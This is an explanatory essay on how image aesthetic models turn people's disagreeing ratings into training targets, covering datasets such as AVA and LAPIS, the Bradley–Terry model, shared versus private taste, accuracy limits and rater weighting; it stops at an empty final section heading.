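# What counts as ground truth when models learn aesthetic judgments from people who disagree

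## Ratings, raters and what a model is trained to predict

Image aesthetic assessment is the branch of computer vision that tries to predict how pleasing people will find a picture. Researchers gather opinions about thousands of images and train a model to score images in line with those opinions. People often disagree about the same picture, but training a model requires a definite target.

*Modeling, Quantifying, and Predicting Subjectivity of Image Aesthetics* (Jang, Lee and Lee, 2022) shows two photographs from an online contest in which members vote from 1 to 10. Both average about 5.92, but the votes for one sit close to that average, since most people found it fair, while the votes for the other run across the whole scale. A model that predicted 5.92 for both would get a perfect result under the usual scoring method. One might also want the model to report that viewers disagree about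 the second photograph, or to predict which side a given viewer will take.

Machine-learning researchers use the term ground truth for the value that a model is trained to predict and scored against. The term suggests that this value is a fact, which causes few problems in object recognition, because a photograph of a dog shows a dog no matter who labels it. An aesthetic score such as 5.92, however, is calculated from people's votes, and whether it reflects any fact beyond those votes is an open question.

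### Asking people

A rater is a person whose scores or choices serve as data, and all the raters behind a dataset form its rater pool. Most researchers ask raters for a number on a scale. Raters for *XPASS-Vis* (2026), a dataset of individual people's ratings, answered the question "how aesthetic do you find this" by choosing one of seven options, from "highly unaesthetic" to "highly aesthetic". Bartho, Thoemmes and Redies (2023), in *Predicting beauty, liking, and aesthetic quality*, compared twelve datasets, some with five ratings per image and some with around two hundred. In one, laboratory participants moved a slider from 0 to 100. In another, nobody was asked a question, and the score comes from how many visitors to the photo site Flickr marked a picture as a favourite, relative to how many viewed it. Parraga, Penacchio and colleagues (2025) complain in *Aesthetics Without Semantics*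 that even when raters are asked a question, the instructions are often so vague that nobody can tell whether they judged beauty, technical quality or both.

The main alternative to scoring is to show raters two images and ask which is better. Non-experts generally find this easier than giving a score, according to *DISRQAD* (2026), a dataset for judging software that sharpens low-resolution images. It also avoids the problem that one person's 7 is another person's 5. But a hundred images make 4,950 possible pairs, so comparing them all takes far more judgments than scoring each one. Raters can also put several images in order, and a ranking of five images contains ten pairwise verdicts.

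Choices are not yet scores. To get from one to the other, researchers mostly use the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 that gives each item a score and ties the gap between two scores to the chance of a win:

probability that A beats B = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If two images have equal scores, each has an even chance of winning. If A's score is higher by 1, A wins about 73% of the time, and if it is higher by 2, about 88%. A computer then finds the scores that make people's actual choices most probable. Adding ten to every score would change no prediction, because the predictions depend only on the gaps between scores. A high score therefore means only that an image tends to beat the others in the collection, all of which might be bad.

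The formula also hides disagreement. If voters split evenly between two pictures, the fitted gap is zero, whether they can hardly tell the pictures apart or half of them love one and detest the other while the rest feel the opposite.

### A contest as a dataset

The two photographs at 5.92 come from AVA (Aesthetic Visual Analysis), a dataset that Murray, Marchesotti and Perronnin (2012) assembled from the contest site DPChallenge. It is among the most widely used datasets in the field, and *From Concepts to Judgments* (2026) still uses it as a test.

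DPChallenge runs themed competitions in which members upload photographs and vote on them. Each competition has a title and a short description. *Discovering beautiful attributes for aesthetic image analysis* (Marchesotti, Murray and Perronnin, 2014) gives the example of "Skyscape", from July 2010, with the instruction "Make the sky the subject of your photo this week." It drew 136 entries and 16,009 votes, about 118 per entry. Murray and her co-authors collected about 255,000 photographs from 1,447 competitions, then merged those with identical titles and descriptions, which left 963. Each photograph has between 78 and 549 votes, with an average of 210.

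DPChallenge's *Challenge Rules*, in a version from January 2004, defined 1 as a "bad" photo and 10 as a "good" one. Voters saw the entries in random order and could not vote on their own entries. The site discarded the votes of anyone who had rated less than a fifth of the entries or whose voting pattern looked like sabotage. Nobody could see other members' votes until the challenge had closed. These rules were decent protection against cheating and following the crowd.

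The votes in AVA rate each photograph as an entry in a themed challenge, not for beauty in general. DPChallenge told voters in its 2004 rules to keep the topic of the challenge "in highest consideration", and in its current *Voting Guidelines* it tells them to "adjust your score accordingly". A 7 in "Skyscape" therefore rates a photograph as an answer to that brief. Parraga and her colleagues imagine a voter favouring an entry to "Bad hair day" because it shows a pet with unruly fur, and Bartho and colleagues count this shifting frame of reference among AVA's major limitations. A model that receives only the pixels has no access to the challenge's title. The votes also don't directly show how large the effect is, because the rules allowed each photograph to enter only one challenge, so none has votes under two themes. A later dataset, EVA, partly avoids the problem by having 30 to 40 people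 rate the aesthetic quality of each of about 4,100 AVA photographs outside the contest.

Two other features of AVA affect what a model can learn from it. Few people enter a contest with a picture they think is ugly, and most of the average scores fall between 4.5 and 6.5, as Parraga and colleagues point out. The dataset also gives the number of voters who chose each score but doesn't identify them, so nobody can trace one voter's scores across pictures.

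### What the model has to reproduce

Researchers can derive several training targets from votes like these. The simplest is an image's mean score across all its raters. *Photo Aesthetics Ranking Network with Attributes and Content Adaptation* (Kong, Shen and colleagues, 2016) uses the mean score from five paid online raters as the ground truth for each photograph in AADB, a dataset of 10,000 Flickr images. Some researchers then reduce the mean to a label of pleasing or unpleasing, using a threshold that is usually 5 on AVA's scale.

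The rating distribution is the share of raters who gave an image each possible score. For an AVA photograph, it consists of ten numbers that add up to one. When a model is trained to predict this distribution, the two pictures at 5.92 have different targets. Murray and colleagues objected to the single score because it doesn't show how much the voters agreed. They also noticed that photographs with widely scattered votes tended to be unconventional.

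Personalised prediction means predicting how a particular person will rate an image. It requires data that link each rating to its rater, by name or code number, which AVA lacks. In *On the Role of Individual Differences in Current Approaches*, Chen, Strafforello and colleagues (2025) use two datasets that have these links, PARA (31,220 photographs and 438 raters) and LAPIS (11,723 artworks and 578 raters). Each image has about 25 ratings, and both datasets include details about each rater, such as age and education.

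All of these targets can be derived from individual ratings. Chen and her co-authors write one person's rating as a row of zeros with a single 1 at the chosen score. Averaging the rows of all the raters gives the rating distribution. The distribution determines the mean, and the mean determines which side of a threshold the image falls on. Each step loses information, so none can be reversed. *GC360IQ* (2026), a study of panoramas stitched together from several photographs, includes an image with a mean of 3.00 that nine people rated 2 and nine others rated 4. A model that predicts 3.00 for this image matches the mean exactly but is off by one point for each of those eighteen people.

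A researcher can also narrow the rater pool before averaging. *AUV-Bench* (2026), a test of how well models judge and design user interfaces, uses the mean of professional designers' ratings on eight criteria as its ground truth. This is still an average, but it measures what qualified people approve of rather than what people like, and somebody has to decide who qualifies. Choosing experts does not eliminate disagreement either, since the designers differed among themselves.

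### Signal and noise

Engineers use "signal" for the part of a measurement they want and "noise" for the rest. With ratings, what counts as signal depends on what the model is trained to predict.

Suppose that a photograph of a foggy harbour averages 6 and one rater gives it an 8. That rater may score everything high. Or the rater may be fond of fog, this year and next. Or it was a good morning, and the same person would give the same picture a 6 next week. Written as a sum:

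rating = shared taste + the rater's habits with the scale + private taste + rating error

Shared taste is the part of the variation in ratings that arises because people in general like some images more than others. Private taste is the part that comes from one person's lasting likes and dislikes, where these differ from other people's. Rating error is the part that the same person would not repeat. A person may rate a foggy landscape highly because they like fog or because they are in a good mood that morning, and separating the two requires asking them to rate it again. The correlation between a person's first and second ratings of the same images is the test–retest reliability, which cannot be computed from AVA because it has only one vote per person per picture.

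When a model is trained to predict the mean score, private taste and rating error are both noise, and averaging over many raters reduces both. A personalised model has to learn each rater's private taste, so only the error is noise. A model trained to predict the distribution of ratings captures the spread that private taste produces, but not which rater has which taste, and it also captures the spread from error.

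This choice is often made implicitly, during data cleaning. *VTONQA* (2026), a dataset of images in which software has dressed people in new clothes, follows a standard procedure. For images whose scores follow a bell curve, a rating counts as an outlier if it lies more than two standard deviations from the image's mean. Raters are dropped if more than 5% of their ratings are outliers and these are split fairly evenly between high and low. The remaining raters' scores are then rescaled to a common average and spread, and averaged for each image. The rescaling is hard to object to, since it only removes differences in how people use the scale. But the rule for dropping raters treats an attentive person with strong and unusual taste the same as a careless one, because both will rate some images far above the average and others far below it. That may be tolerable when the question is whether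 a jacket fits. Taylor, Agnew and colleagues (2026), in *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment*, side with critics of such filtering, who argue that disagreement between raters can come from differences in their lives.

### Training and marking

Training repeatedly adjusts the model to reduce the error between its output and the target for each image. Kong and colleagues combined two penalties. One grows with the squared difference between the predicted score and the mean score. The other applies when the model puts two images in the wrong order or separates their scores by too small a margin. Because AADB records who gave each score, they could also use pairs scored by the same person, whose judgments they expected to be more consistent with each other than with another person's.

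Researchers then test the model on images it has not seen, usually by measuring the correlation between its predictions and the ratings. Correlation runs from 1 (predictions and ratings rise together perfectly) through 0 (no relation) to −1. Pearson correlation measures how closely the two follow a straight line, while Spearman correlation measures only how closely they agree on the order of the images. Neither measures the size of the errors, so a model that scored every photograph two points too low would still have a perfect correlation. For this reason, *AI Outperforms Humans in Personalized Image Aesthetics Assessment* (2026) relies on the mean absolute error, the average distance between prediction and rating.

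When the data are choices between pairs of images, the natural measure is pairwise accuracy, the share of pairs in which the model gives the higher score to the image that people chose. Guessing gives 50%. The upper limit is often well below 100%, because if 60 out of 100 voters prefer the image on the left, no model can match more than 60 of those votes. Whether an accuracy of 65% is poor or close to the best possible depends on how much the voters agreed.

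A reward model is trained on human preferences, and its scores are used to judge or tune an image generator. Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, trained one on about 5 million votes from Arena, a site where visitors compare the output of AI systems. They added a final layer to an existing model that handles text and images, so that it returns a single score for a prompt and a picture. They then trained it to predict votes from the difference between two pictures' scores, using the Bradley–Terry formula. Ordinary Bradley–Terry fitting scores only items that people have compared, but a reward model can also score pictures nobody has voted on, which include nearly everything a generator produces.

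### Where the scores go

Developers of image generators use learned aesthetic scores to choose training images. *WeLM-Image* (2026), from a team at Tencent, describes filtering about 5 billion images down to 0.6 billion and scoring those with an aesthetic model that helps set the training mix. That model learned from pairwise judgments by people or by other models. Its stated aim is to capture the team's own criteria for "visually appealing and trainable images", a narrower target than beauty. The *ERNIE-Image Technical Report* (2026) describes a scorer built from human annotations of material ranging from film photography to anime and posters. The LAION-Aesthetics Predictor, an older and much-copied tool, helped select training images for early versions of Stable Diffusion, and researchers also use it to grade finished generators.

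The score can also be used to tune a generator. Ban and colleagues had two generators, FLUX.2-dev and Ideogram-4, produce 24 images for each prompt, scored them with the reward model and several other checks, and trained the generator towards the highest-scoring images. Tuning doesn't have to use human votes directly. In *Mage-Flow* (2026), the aesthetic reward comes from an AI judge that works through a list of yes-or-no quality criteria, so the taste it reflects is presumably a mix of the team's criteria and whatever the judge learned in its own training.

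Scores are also used to rank the generators. On Arena's leaderboard, visitors vote between two images without knowing which system made each one. Their votes give each system an Elo rating, as in chess, where a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of comparisons. When a generator has been tuned on the preferences of Arena's voters, its rating therefore comes from the same group.

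## How much disagreement is taste and how much is error

How closely a model can match people's ratings depends on how much of their disagreement is lasting taste and how much is chance. Psychologists measure the two by treating each rating as a sum of five parts:

rating = overall mean + image effect + rater effect + rater-by-image effect + error

The overall mean is the average of every rating in the dataset. An image effect is the difference between an image's average rating and the overall mean, and a rater effect is the difference between a person's average rating and the overall mean. Shared taste is measured by how much the image effects differ from each other. Private taste is the rater-by-image effect, which is how far a person's lasting opinion of an image differs from what we would expect given the image's average and the person's average.

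The foggy harbour averages 6, and one rater gave it an 8. If all the photographs together average 5 and this rater's own scores average 5.5, the image effect is +1 and the rater effect is +0.5, so the first three terms add up to 6.5. The other 1.5 points are private taste and error together, and a single score doesn't show how to divide them. A thousand more raters would make the harbour's average very precise but leave the same 1.5 points unexplained.

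A second rating from the same person does help, because private taste comes back and error doesn't. One repeat could be a coincidence, so researchers pool repeats over many people and images. They work with variance, the average squared distance from the mean, because the variances of unrelated parts simply add up. They subtract the first three terms from every rating and compare what is left over from the two rounds:

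variance of the leftovers in one round = private taste + error

covariance of the leftovers across the two rounds = private taste

Covariance measures how much two sets of numbers rise and fall together, and unrelated errors add nothing to it on average. With one rating per person per image, we have only the first equation, which has two unknowns.

The method assumes that a rater's errors in the two rounds are unrelated. If a rater remembers giving an 8 and repeats it out of habit, the method counts any error in that score as taste. It also counts a change in a rater's taste between the rounds as error.

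### Reliable averages from raters who disagree

In the early 2000s most experts on facial attractiveness wrote that people largely agree about which faces are attractive. Their evidence was usually Cronbach's alpha, a statistic that estimates how well the average scores from one group of raters would correlate with the averages from another group of the same size. Hönekopp (2006), in *Once More*, objected that alpha depends on the number of raters as well as on their agreement:

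alpha = n × r / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

Here n is the number of raters and r is the average correlation between two of them. Eighty raters with an average correlation of only 0.10 produce an alpha of 0.90. Their private tastes and errors mostly cancel out in the average, so it reliably reflects the little they share.

Real ratings show the same gap. *Intense Beauty Requires Intense Pleasure* reports beauty ratings of OASIS, a standard image set in emotion research. When the ratings were randomly split in half, the average scores for each image correlated at 0.976 between the halves, while one participant's ratings correlated with another's at about 0.40. A high alpha therefore means that another pool of similar raters would have produced nearly the same mean scores, but not that many individuals would accept them.

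A correlation of 0.40 between raters doesn't establish that taste is mostly private, because people's own ratings can also vary over time. Test–retest reliability, the correlation between a person's ratings on two occasions, limits how closely people can agree with each other. Hönekopp asks the reader to imagine that raters who correlate at 0.40 with each other also correlate at 0.40 with themselves a week later. Everything stable in their ratings would then be shared. In *Inter-rater agreement in trait judgements from faces*, people who rated unfamiliar faces for gender correlated with themselves at 0.87 and with each other at 0.79, so nearly all the stable variation was shared. For dominance, the figures were 0.62 and 0.37, so private standards could explain much more of the stable variation.

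### Hönekopp's index

To compare private and shared taste, Hönekopp left out error and divided the variance from private taste by the combined variance from both. He called the result the beholder index. It ranges from 0, when all stable taste is shared, to 1, when all of it is private.

The awkward term is the rater effect, and he explains why with an example. Three faces, Peter's, Paul's and Mary's, average 3, 4 and 5. Anne consistently rates them 3, 4 and 7, so she has a private liking for Mary's face. Jessica consistently rates them 1, 2 and 3. She may only be using the bottom of the scale, in which case she agrees with the average completely. Or she may really find all three less attractive than other people do, and would sooner stay at home with a book than go out with Paul. Hönekopp therefore calculated the index both ways:

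bi₁ = rater-by-image / (rater-by-image + image)

bi₂ = (rater-by-image + rater) / (rater-by-image + rater + image)

The first version treats Jessica's low scores as a habit with the scale, and the second treats them as taste.

He ran three experiments in which people rated photographs of faces from 1 to 7, then rated them again a week later in a new order. In the first, 31 white raters judged 77 white faces. In the second, Asian, Black and white raters judged 60 faces drawn equally from the same groups, to give private taste as much scope as possible. In the third, 100 students rated 54 white faces. Retest reliability was 0.72 to 0.74 throughout, while pairs of raters correlated at 0.31 to 0.43. In the three experiments, the first version of the index was 0.49, 0.56 and 0.44, and the second was 0.57, 0.65 and 0.57, so private taste counts for about as much as shared taste in judgments of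 faces.

The third experiment also gave some evidence about raters like Jessica. People look longer at attractive faces, so Hönekopp timed how long the raters looked. Those who gave higher scores overall also tended to look longer, with correlations between 0.23 and 0.31. The relation is weak, but habits in using the scale would not produce it, so at least part of the rater effect reflects how much raters like the faces. Rescaling every rater to the same average, a common way to remove scale habits, therefore probably removes a little taste as well.

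The index depends on which faces a study includes, as Hönekopp himself showed. He split each set of faces into the middle half, whose average ratings were all similar, and the top and bottom quarters. The first version of the index rose to 0.84 for the middle half and fell to 0.35 for the extremes. The raters were the same people, and the variance from their private taste was almost the same for both groups (0.64 and 0.68), but the variance between faces was 0.13 for the middle half and 1.26 for the extremes. He gives the example of a study with two faces, Leonardo DiCaprio's and George Clooney's. Almost everyone finds both attractive, so any steady preference for one over the other counts as private taste. A study that mixed film stars with people who have facial deformities would seem to show that taste is mostly shared.

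A statement such as "half of taste is private" therefore applies only to a particular group of people and a particular set of pictures. In AVA, most pictures have similar mean scores, so shared taste can explain little of the variation in ratings. A developer could raise the agreement in a dataset, and therefore a model's apparent accuracy, by adding a few thousand pictures that everyone dislikes.

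### Faces, landscapes and abstract paintings

Private taste plausibly matters more for abstract art than for faces. *Private and Shared Taste in Art and Face Appreciation* (Leder, Goller and colleagues, 2016) repeated Hönekopp's procedure with 95 women in Vienna, mostly psychology students, who rated 100 abstract paintings and 100 male faces twice, a week apart. To avoid inflating the index with a narrow range of pictures, the team used earlier ratings to pick equal numbers of better-liked and less-liked images in each category.

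About half the women rated the pictures by their own taste. The table gives their results beside Hönekopp's, as percentages of the total variance in ratings. Each row adds up to slightly less than 100 because differences between sessions account for a few points.

| Ratings | Shared taste | Private taste | Rater effect | Error | bi₁ | bi₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hönekopp, 77 white faces | 34 | 33 | 13 | 18 | 0.49 | 0.57 |
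| Hönekopp, 60 faces from three groups | 26 | 33 | 15 | 22 | 0.56 | 0.65 |
| Hönekopp, 54 white faces | 33 | 26 | 19 | 19 | 0.44 | 0.57 |
| Leder and colleagues, 100 male faces | 45 | 26 | 10 | 18 | 0.36 | 0.44 |
| Leder and colleagues, 100 abstract paintings | 16 | 47 | 13 | 23 | 0.74 | 0.79 |

The women disagreed far more about the paintings than about the faces, but they were only slightly less consistent with themselves (0.71 against 0.80), so most of the extra disagreement was taste. A developer who treated that taste as noise would discard the largest component in the data. Leder and colleagues gave no margins of error for these percentages because they thought the usual ones misleading. Small differences between rows therefore deserve little weight, but the gap between 0.36 and 0.74 is large.

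The other women rated each picture as they thought people in general would. For the paintings, they disagreed about what others like almost as much as the first group disagreed about what they liked themselves. Private taste fell from 47% of the variance to 38%, error rose from 23% to 31%, and shared taste stayed at about 18%. The average scores from the two groups correlated at 0.98 for faces but only 0.64 for paintings, so for abstract art the raters' idea of general taste was a poor guide to the actual average.

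Vessel, Maurer and colleagues (2018), in *Stronger shared taste for natural aesthetic domains*, extended the comparison to five kinds of image, each rated by a separate group of people. They measured the correlation between one person's ratings and the average of everyone else's. Isik and Vessel (2019), in *Continuous ratings of movie watching reveal idiosyncratic dynamics of aesthetic enjoyment*, report the results as 0.85 for faces, 0.60 for natural landscapes, 0.38 to 0.40 for the outsides and insides of buildings, and 0.31 for artworks. These correlations are higher than those between two individuals because averaging removes most of the other people's individual differences. With many raters, squaring them gives roughly the correlation between two individuals, which is about 0.72 for faces and 0.10 for artworks.

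The difference in agreement might have come from using separate groups of people, so in a second experiment the same participants rated both landscapes and building exteriors. They again agreed more about the landscapes. Participants were about equally consistent with themselves for all five kinds of image, which rules out the possibility that people answer more carelessly about buildings and art. Vessel and colleagues suggest that faces and landscapes matter to everyone's behaviour in similar ways, whereas buildings and paintings matter to different people for different reasons. The results are compatible with that explanation, but the experiments didn't test it.

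The category alone also doesn't determine how much people agree. When Isik and Vessel showed 50 people half-minute films of landscapes and dance, agreement on the landscapes at first viewing was only 0.44 in one group and 0.50 in the other, not much above the 0.43 and 0.40 for dance. They had matched the two sets of films on how much viewers' ratings varied, which would shrink any difference in agreement. The landscapes were also all artistic footage, such as drone shots and time-lapse, so they may have resembled Hönekopp's middling faces, differing too little in quality to reveal shared taste.

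### People with unusual taste

The variance figures describe a whole group, but individuals within it differ in how closely they follow the average. Chen, Chang and colleagues (2022), in *"Taste typicality" is a foundational and multi-modal dimension of ordinary aesthetic experience*, had 200 people rate 88 everyday images (a brick wall, some clouds, an office) and 88 everyday sounds (typing, thunder, a hair dryer). They defined a person's taste typicality as the correlation between that person's ratings and the average of everyone else's. For images it averaged 0.66 and ranged from about 0.32 to 0.84. Nobody had a negative score, which would have meant tastes opposite to the group's overall. People with unusual taste in images also tended to have unusual taste in sounds, with correlations of 0.24 in the first hundred people and 0.33 in the second.

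Chen and colleagues go further and call typicality the primary way in which tastes differ. They looked for the few underlying patterns that best reproduce all the ratings. For images, the first pattern accounted for 46% of the variance and the second for 5%, and people's positions on the first were almost identical to their typicality scores. But the first pattern is mostly shared taste. If people's ratings correlate with the average at about 0.66, the average alone reproduces about 0.66², or 44%, of the variance in their ratings. People do differ in how closely they follow the shared pattern, but the 46% doesn't measure how much they differ, so it is weaker support for the claim than it seems.

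A low typicality score also doesn't show what someone likes, because two people can both be far from the average and have nothing in common. Bignardi, Smit and colleagues (2024) make this point with twins in *Genetic effects on variability in visual aesthetic evaluations*. They reanalysed ratings of abstract images, scenes and faces by 1,547 Australian twins, who had rated some of the images twice, and checked the results for scenes and faces in a second sample of 1,231. Lasting differences between individuals, including how high they rated overall, made up 69% of the variance in ratings for abstract images, 44% for faces and 35% for scenes. The team had excluded people whose repeat ratings correlated with their first ratings at less than 0.5, so error makes up a smaller share of the variance than it would if everyone had been included.

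Average agreement was 0.64 between identical twins, 0.60 between fraternal twins and 0.54 between unrelated people of similar age. Genes therefore seem to have only a small influence on which pictures a person prefers. They had more to do with how typical a person's taste was. Genetic differences were associated with about a third of the variation in typicality for scenes and faces, but none for abstract images, where 29% was associated with the environment that twins share.

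The twin data also bear on the question about Jessica. A person's average rating was partly heritable, with estimates from 26% to 41%. Some of that could reflect a general habit of giving high or low numbers, so the team used a second task in which people rated the same faces on something other than their looks. After removing what the two tasks shared, the team still found a heritability of 27% for scenes and 29% for faces. This supports Hönekopp's suspicion that the rater effect contains some liking. Bignardi and colleagues also found that their raters differed mainly in overall generosity, not typicality, and they contrast this with Chen and colleagues' findings. But Chen's team had rescaled everyone to the same average before looking for patterns, which removes differences in generosity.

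### How accurate a model could be

The same arithmetic gives a limit on the accuracy of a model. *XPASS-Vis* has what is needed, because each of its 129 raters saw 12 artworks, 12 fashion photographs and 12 landscapes a second time during about two weeks of rating. For artworks, agreement between raters was 0.24. The statistic is an intraclass correlation, which is the share of all the variance in ratings that comes from differences between images. Test–retest reliability was 0.57. Shared taste contributes to both numbers, while private taste contributes only to the second, because a person has the same private taste at both viewings. So, roughly:

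shared taste = 24%

private taste = 57% − 24% = 33%

error = 100% − 57% = 43%

This split is an original estimate from the published figures; XPASS-Vis does not report it. The same subtraction gives 19% shared and 39% private taste for fashion, and 23% shared and 36% private taste for landscapes.

Now imagine a model that knows the consensus perfectly, meaning the average that an unlimited number of such raters would give to each artwork. Its predictions vary only with shared taste. Their correlation with one person's ratings is the standard deviation of the shared part divided by the standard deviation of the whole rating, which is the square root of the shared part's portion of the variance:

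best possible consensus score: √0.24 ≈ 0.49

perfect model of one person's taste: √0.57 ≈ 0.75

Even a perfect personal model can score no higher than 0.75 against single ratings, because it can't predict the part of a rating that the rater wouldn't repeat. Averaging two ratings of the same item by the same person would halve the error variance and raise the limit to about 0.85.

*The shape of individual differences in judgment* (Higashi, 2026) reports observed values for the same artworks and raters. The average of other people's scores correlated with an individual's ratings at 0.48, which is already close to the limit for an average. A personal model that had seen 100 of the individual's own ratings reached 0.51, still far below the limit for a personal model. Squaring these correlations shows that the average accounts for about 23% of the variance in a person's ratings and the personal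 model for about 26%, a gain of three points when about thirty points of private taste are available. Other ways of personalising do a little better, and the best model tried in XPASS-Vis reached a rank correlation of 0.54.

The estimate is flawed because the two reliability figures treat rater averages differently. When one person scores everything higher than another, this lowers the agreement figure of 0.24 but doesn't affect either person's correlation with their own earlier ratings. The two percentages are therefore shares of slightly different totals. If differences in rater averages make up 13% of the variance, as they did for the abstract paintings in Vienna, leaving them out of both totals would raise shared taste to about 28%, lower private taste to about 29%, and raise the limit for a consensus score from 0.49 to 0.53.

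The observed 0.48 offers a check on this correction. Only about 13 people rated each artwork, so their average is itself an imprecise version of the consensus. If two people correlate at r, then one person should correlate with the average of n others at:

r × √n / √(1 + (n − 1) × r)

For about 12 other raters, an r of 0.24 gives 0.44, which is lower than Higashi found, and an r of 0.28 gives 0.48. The corrected split seems closer to the truth, but none of these numbers is precise to two decimal places. Each person repeated only 12 artworks, and XPASS-Vis excluded the raters whose repeated scores differed most, so the remaining raters look more consistent than people in general.

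### What form the disagreement takes

A developer who knows that 30% of the variance is private taste still has to decide how to model it. Higashi distinguishes three forms it could take. Suppose that most people prefer figurative paintings to abstract ones. Everyone might share this preference but feel it more or less strongly. Or the preference might vary so much that some people prefer abstract paintings. Or private taste might be specific to individual pictures, as when a man likes a portrait because the sitter resembles his aunt, which no one could predict from the painting's general qualities.

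To find out which form fits, Higashi built four models, each allowing more freedom than the one before, and tested them on ten public datasets with about 20,000 raters. The models describe every image by eight numbers, which are its positions on eight shared qualities. The qualities come out of the training and need not have names. To predict a rating, a model multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and adds a constant. A network reads some of a person's ratings and condenses them into four numbers, from which the model works out that person's weights. The four models differ in what may vary from person to person:

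- D0 gives everyone the same weights.
- D1 multiplies each common weight by a positive number of the person's own. If the common weight on "figurative" is +0.6, one person's may be +0.1 and another's +1.5, but nobody's can be negative.
- D2 lets the weights take any value, so a person can have −0.5 and prefer abstract paintings.
- D3 adds a separate personal adjustment for every single image.

Higashi tested each model on people whose ratings were not in its training data, giving it some of their ratings and having it predict the rest. The point at which making the model more flexible stops improving these predictions indicates the form of the disagreement.

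This approach can separate taste from error without anyone rating a picture twice, because the models look for tastes that extend over many images. In LAPIS, Higashi split the artworks into halves and measured each rater's preference for abstract over figurative art in each half. The two measurements correlated at 0.96, too high to be chance. In another dataset, 60 people each rated all 5,500 faces. Once the averages were removed, what remained of a single rating was almost all noise, with a retest correlation of 0.12, but the pattern of which raters resembled one another was almost perfectly stable between halves of the data (0.975). Without repeat ratings, a liking confined to a single picture still can't be distinguished from error.

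D1 was enough for faces. In the London Set, 2,501 people rated the attractiveness of 102 faces. The average of other people's ratings correlated with an individual's at 0.59. Given 20 of the individual's ratings, D1 raised the correlation to 0.62, and D2 added only 0.001. D2 had a small advantage on two other sets of judgments about faces, but Higashi could not interpret it.

For the LAPIS artworks, both steps raised the correlation, which after 100 ratings per person was 0.43 with D0, 0.55 with D1 and 0.58 with D2. Results differed between the two photograph datasets. In EVA, D2 improved on D1 by 0.020, more than D1 had improved on D0, but in AADB there was no detectable difference between D2 and D1. Shared taste was weakest for a collection of jokes, yet letting people's weights reverse made little difference, so low agreement does not by itself show that people want opposite things.

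D3 failed in Higashi's test, where its correlation fell to 0.20, compared with 0.44 for D1, on London faces that neither the model nor the rater had seen. But he trained D3 only on faces, and an adjustment learned for one picture cannot carry over to another. Whether people have strong attachments to individual artworks remains open, and such attachments could explain some of the gap between 0.51 and 0.75 in XPASS-Vis. So could tastes that eight qualities don't capture, or a sample of 100 ratings too small to reveal them.

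### Opposite preferences in one continuous spread

Comparing D1 with D2 cannot reliably show whether raters have opposite preferences, because D1 can get around its restriction by learning two copies of the same quality. One copy counts in favour of figurative paintings and the other against, and D1 can give more weight to whichever suits the rater. Higashi therefore added what he calls a sign check. He estimated each rater's weights directly from that rater's scores, without the network that condenses them, and compared the signs of those weights with the signs for the whole group. He also measured how much accuracy fell when he forced a rater's weights to keep the group's signs.

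Forcing the signs made no meaningful difference for faces. None of the 60 people who had rated 5,500 faces had weights that pointed against the group's overall, and in the London Set only 1.6% of raters did. For LAPIS, forcing the signs lowered the correlation by 0.046 on average, and 9.6% of raters had weights that pointed against the group's.

LAPIS raters differed most along one direction, which accounted for 64% of the variance in their weights and corresponded closely to a liking for abstract or figurative art. The group as a whole leaned towards figurative works, but 28% of raters leaned the other way. These raters differ from the group in this one preference, whereas the 9.6% are those whose tastes run against the group's when all the qualities are taken together.

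These 28% are one side of a single distribution rather than a separate group, with most raters near the middle and fewer towards either end. The group's weight was only 0.62 standard deviations from zero, and a bell curve centred there would put about 27% of people on the far side of zero. Higashi also simulated raters under each possibility. A continuous spread reproduced the pattern in LAPIS, including the advantage of D2, but a population in which exactly a tenth of people had reversed preferences did not. EVA showed a similar but weaker spread, and the 29% of raters on the far side preferred still lifes and close-ups to the landscapes and architecture that the majority liked.

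A mean score gets the order wrong for people who prefer abstract art. Other things being equal, it ranks a figurative painting above an abstract one, and more votes from the same rater pool would only make it do so more consistently. Sorting raters by background would do little to identify these people. Higashi could predict over 80% of the variance in liking for abstract art from the four numbers that summarise a person, but could not recover the person's age, sex or self-reported interest in art from them.

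Higashi warns against treating the 28% as a fact about artworks or people in general, since the tail was much smaller when students in Japan and China rated some of the same works. The study reanalyses existing data and was not preregistered. He settled on the four models after analysing the first dataset, and on his interpretation of the artworks after seeing their results. The exact loss from forcing the signs depends on how the model defines its eight qualities, although the order of the datasets stayed the same when he changed the definition. Outside faces, the evidence is one collection of artworks with two groups of raters, two photograph collections that gave conflicting results, and one set of jokes. No dataset had the same people rate both faces and artworks, so some of the contrast between the two may come from differences between the raters.

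## Training on one score for everyone

Most aesthetic models give an image the same score for every viewer. Building one requires reducing many people's conflicting ratings to a single number, which treats personal taste as noise, along with rating error. Much of this happens through averaging, but developers also decide whom to accept as a rater and how much weight to give each one, and they often leave out images that people couldn't agree on.

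### Screening and weighting raters

*HPSv3* (Ma, Shui and colleagues, 2025) describes a reward model for generated images and the dataset used to train it. Before recruiting raters, the researchers had 20 professional artists judge 600 pairs of images, and the artists reached what the paper calls an 80% convergence rate. Prospective raters then had to match the artists' verdict on at least 16 of 20 pairs chosen at random from the 600.

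Someone who clicked at random would pass this test about 0.6% of the time, so it screens out careless people well. But an attentive person who sides with the artists on 65% of pairs would pass only about 12% of the time. The 80% pass mark also required newcomers to agree with the artists about as often as the artists agreed with each other.

A developer can instead keep every rater and give some of them more weight. The classic method comes from medicine. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) estimates how often each observer makes mistakes in a patient's record when nobody knows the true answers. The procedure starts with a rough guess at those answers, such as the majority answer. It estimates each observer's error rate by comparing their answers with the guess, then works out the answers again, giving more weight to the observers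 who seem reliable. It repeats these two steps until the answers settle.

For a yes-or-no question where both answers are equally likely beforehand, an observer who is right with probability p gets this weight:

weight = ln(p / (1 − p))

An observer who is right 90% of the time has a weight of 2.20, and one who is right 60% of the time has a weight of 0.41, so a single 90% observer outvotes five 60% observers.

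This makes sense for a medical record, because the patient either had measles or didn't. Suppose instead that ten people look at pairs of paintings, each with one figurative and one abstract work. Seven always choose the figurative painting and three always choose the abstract one, so all ten are perfectly consistent. Starting from the majority's choices, the procedure estimates that the seven never make mistakes and the three always do. A rater who is right less than half the time gets a negative weight, so each vote for an abstract painting counts as evidence for the figurative one. Real raters are less extreme, but a method that assumes one true answer can record steady dissent only as error.

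### How the loss function sets the target

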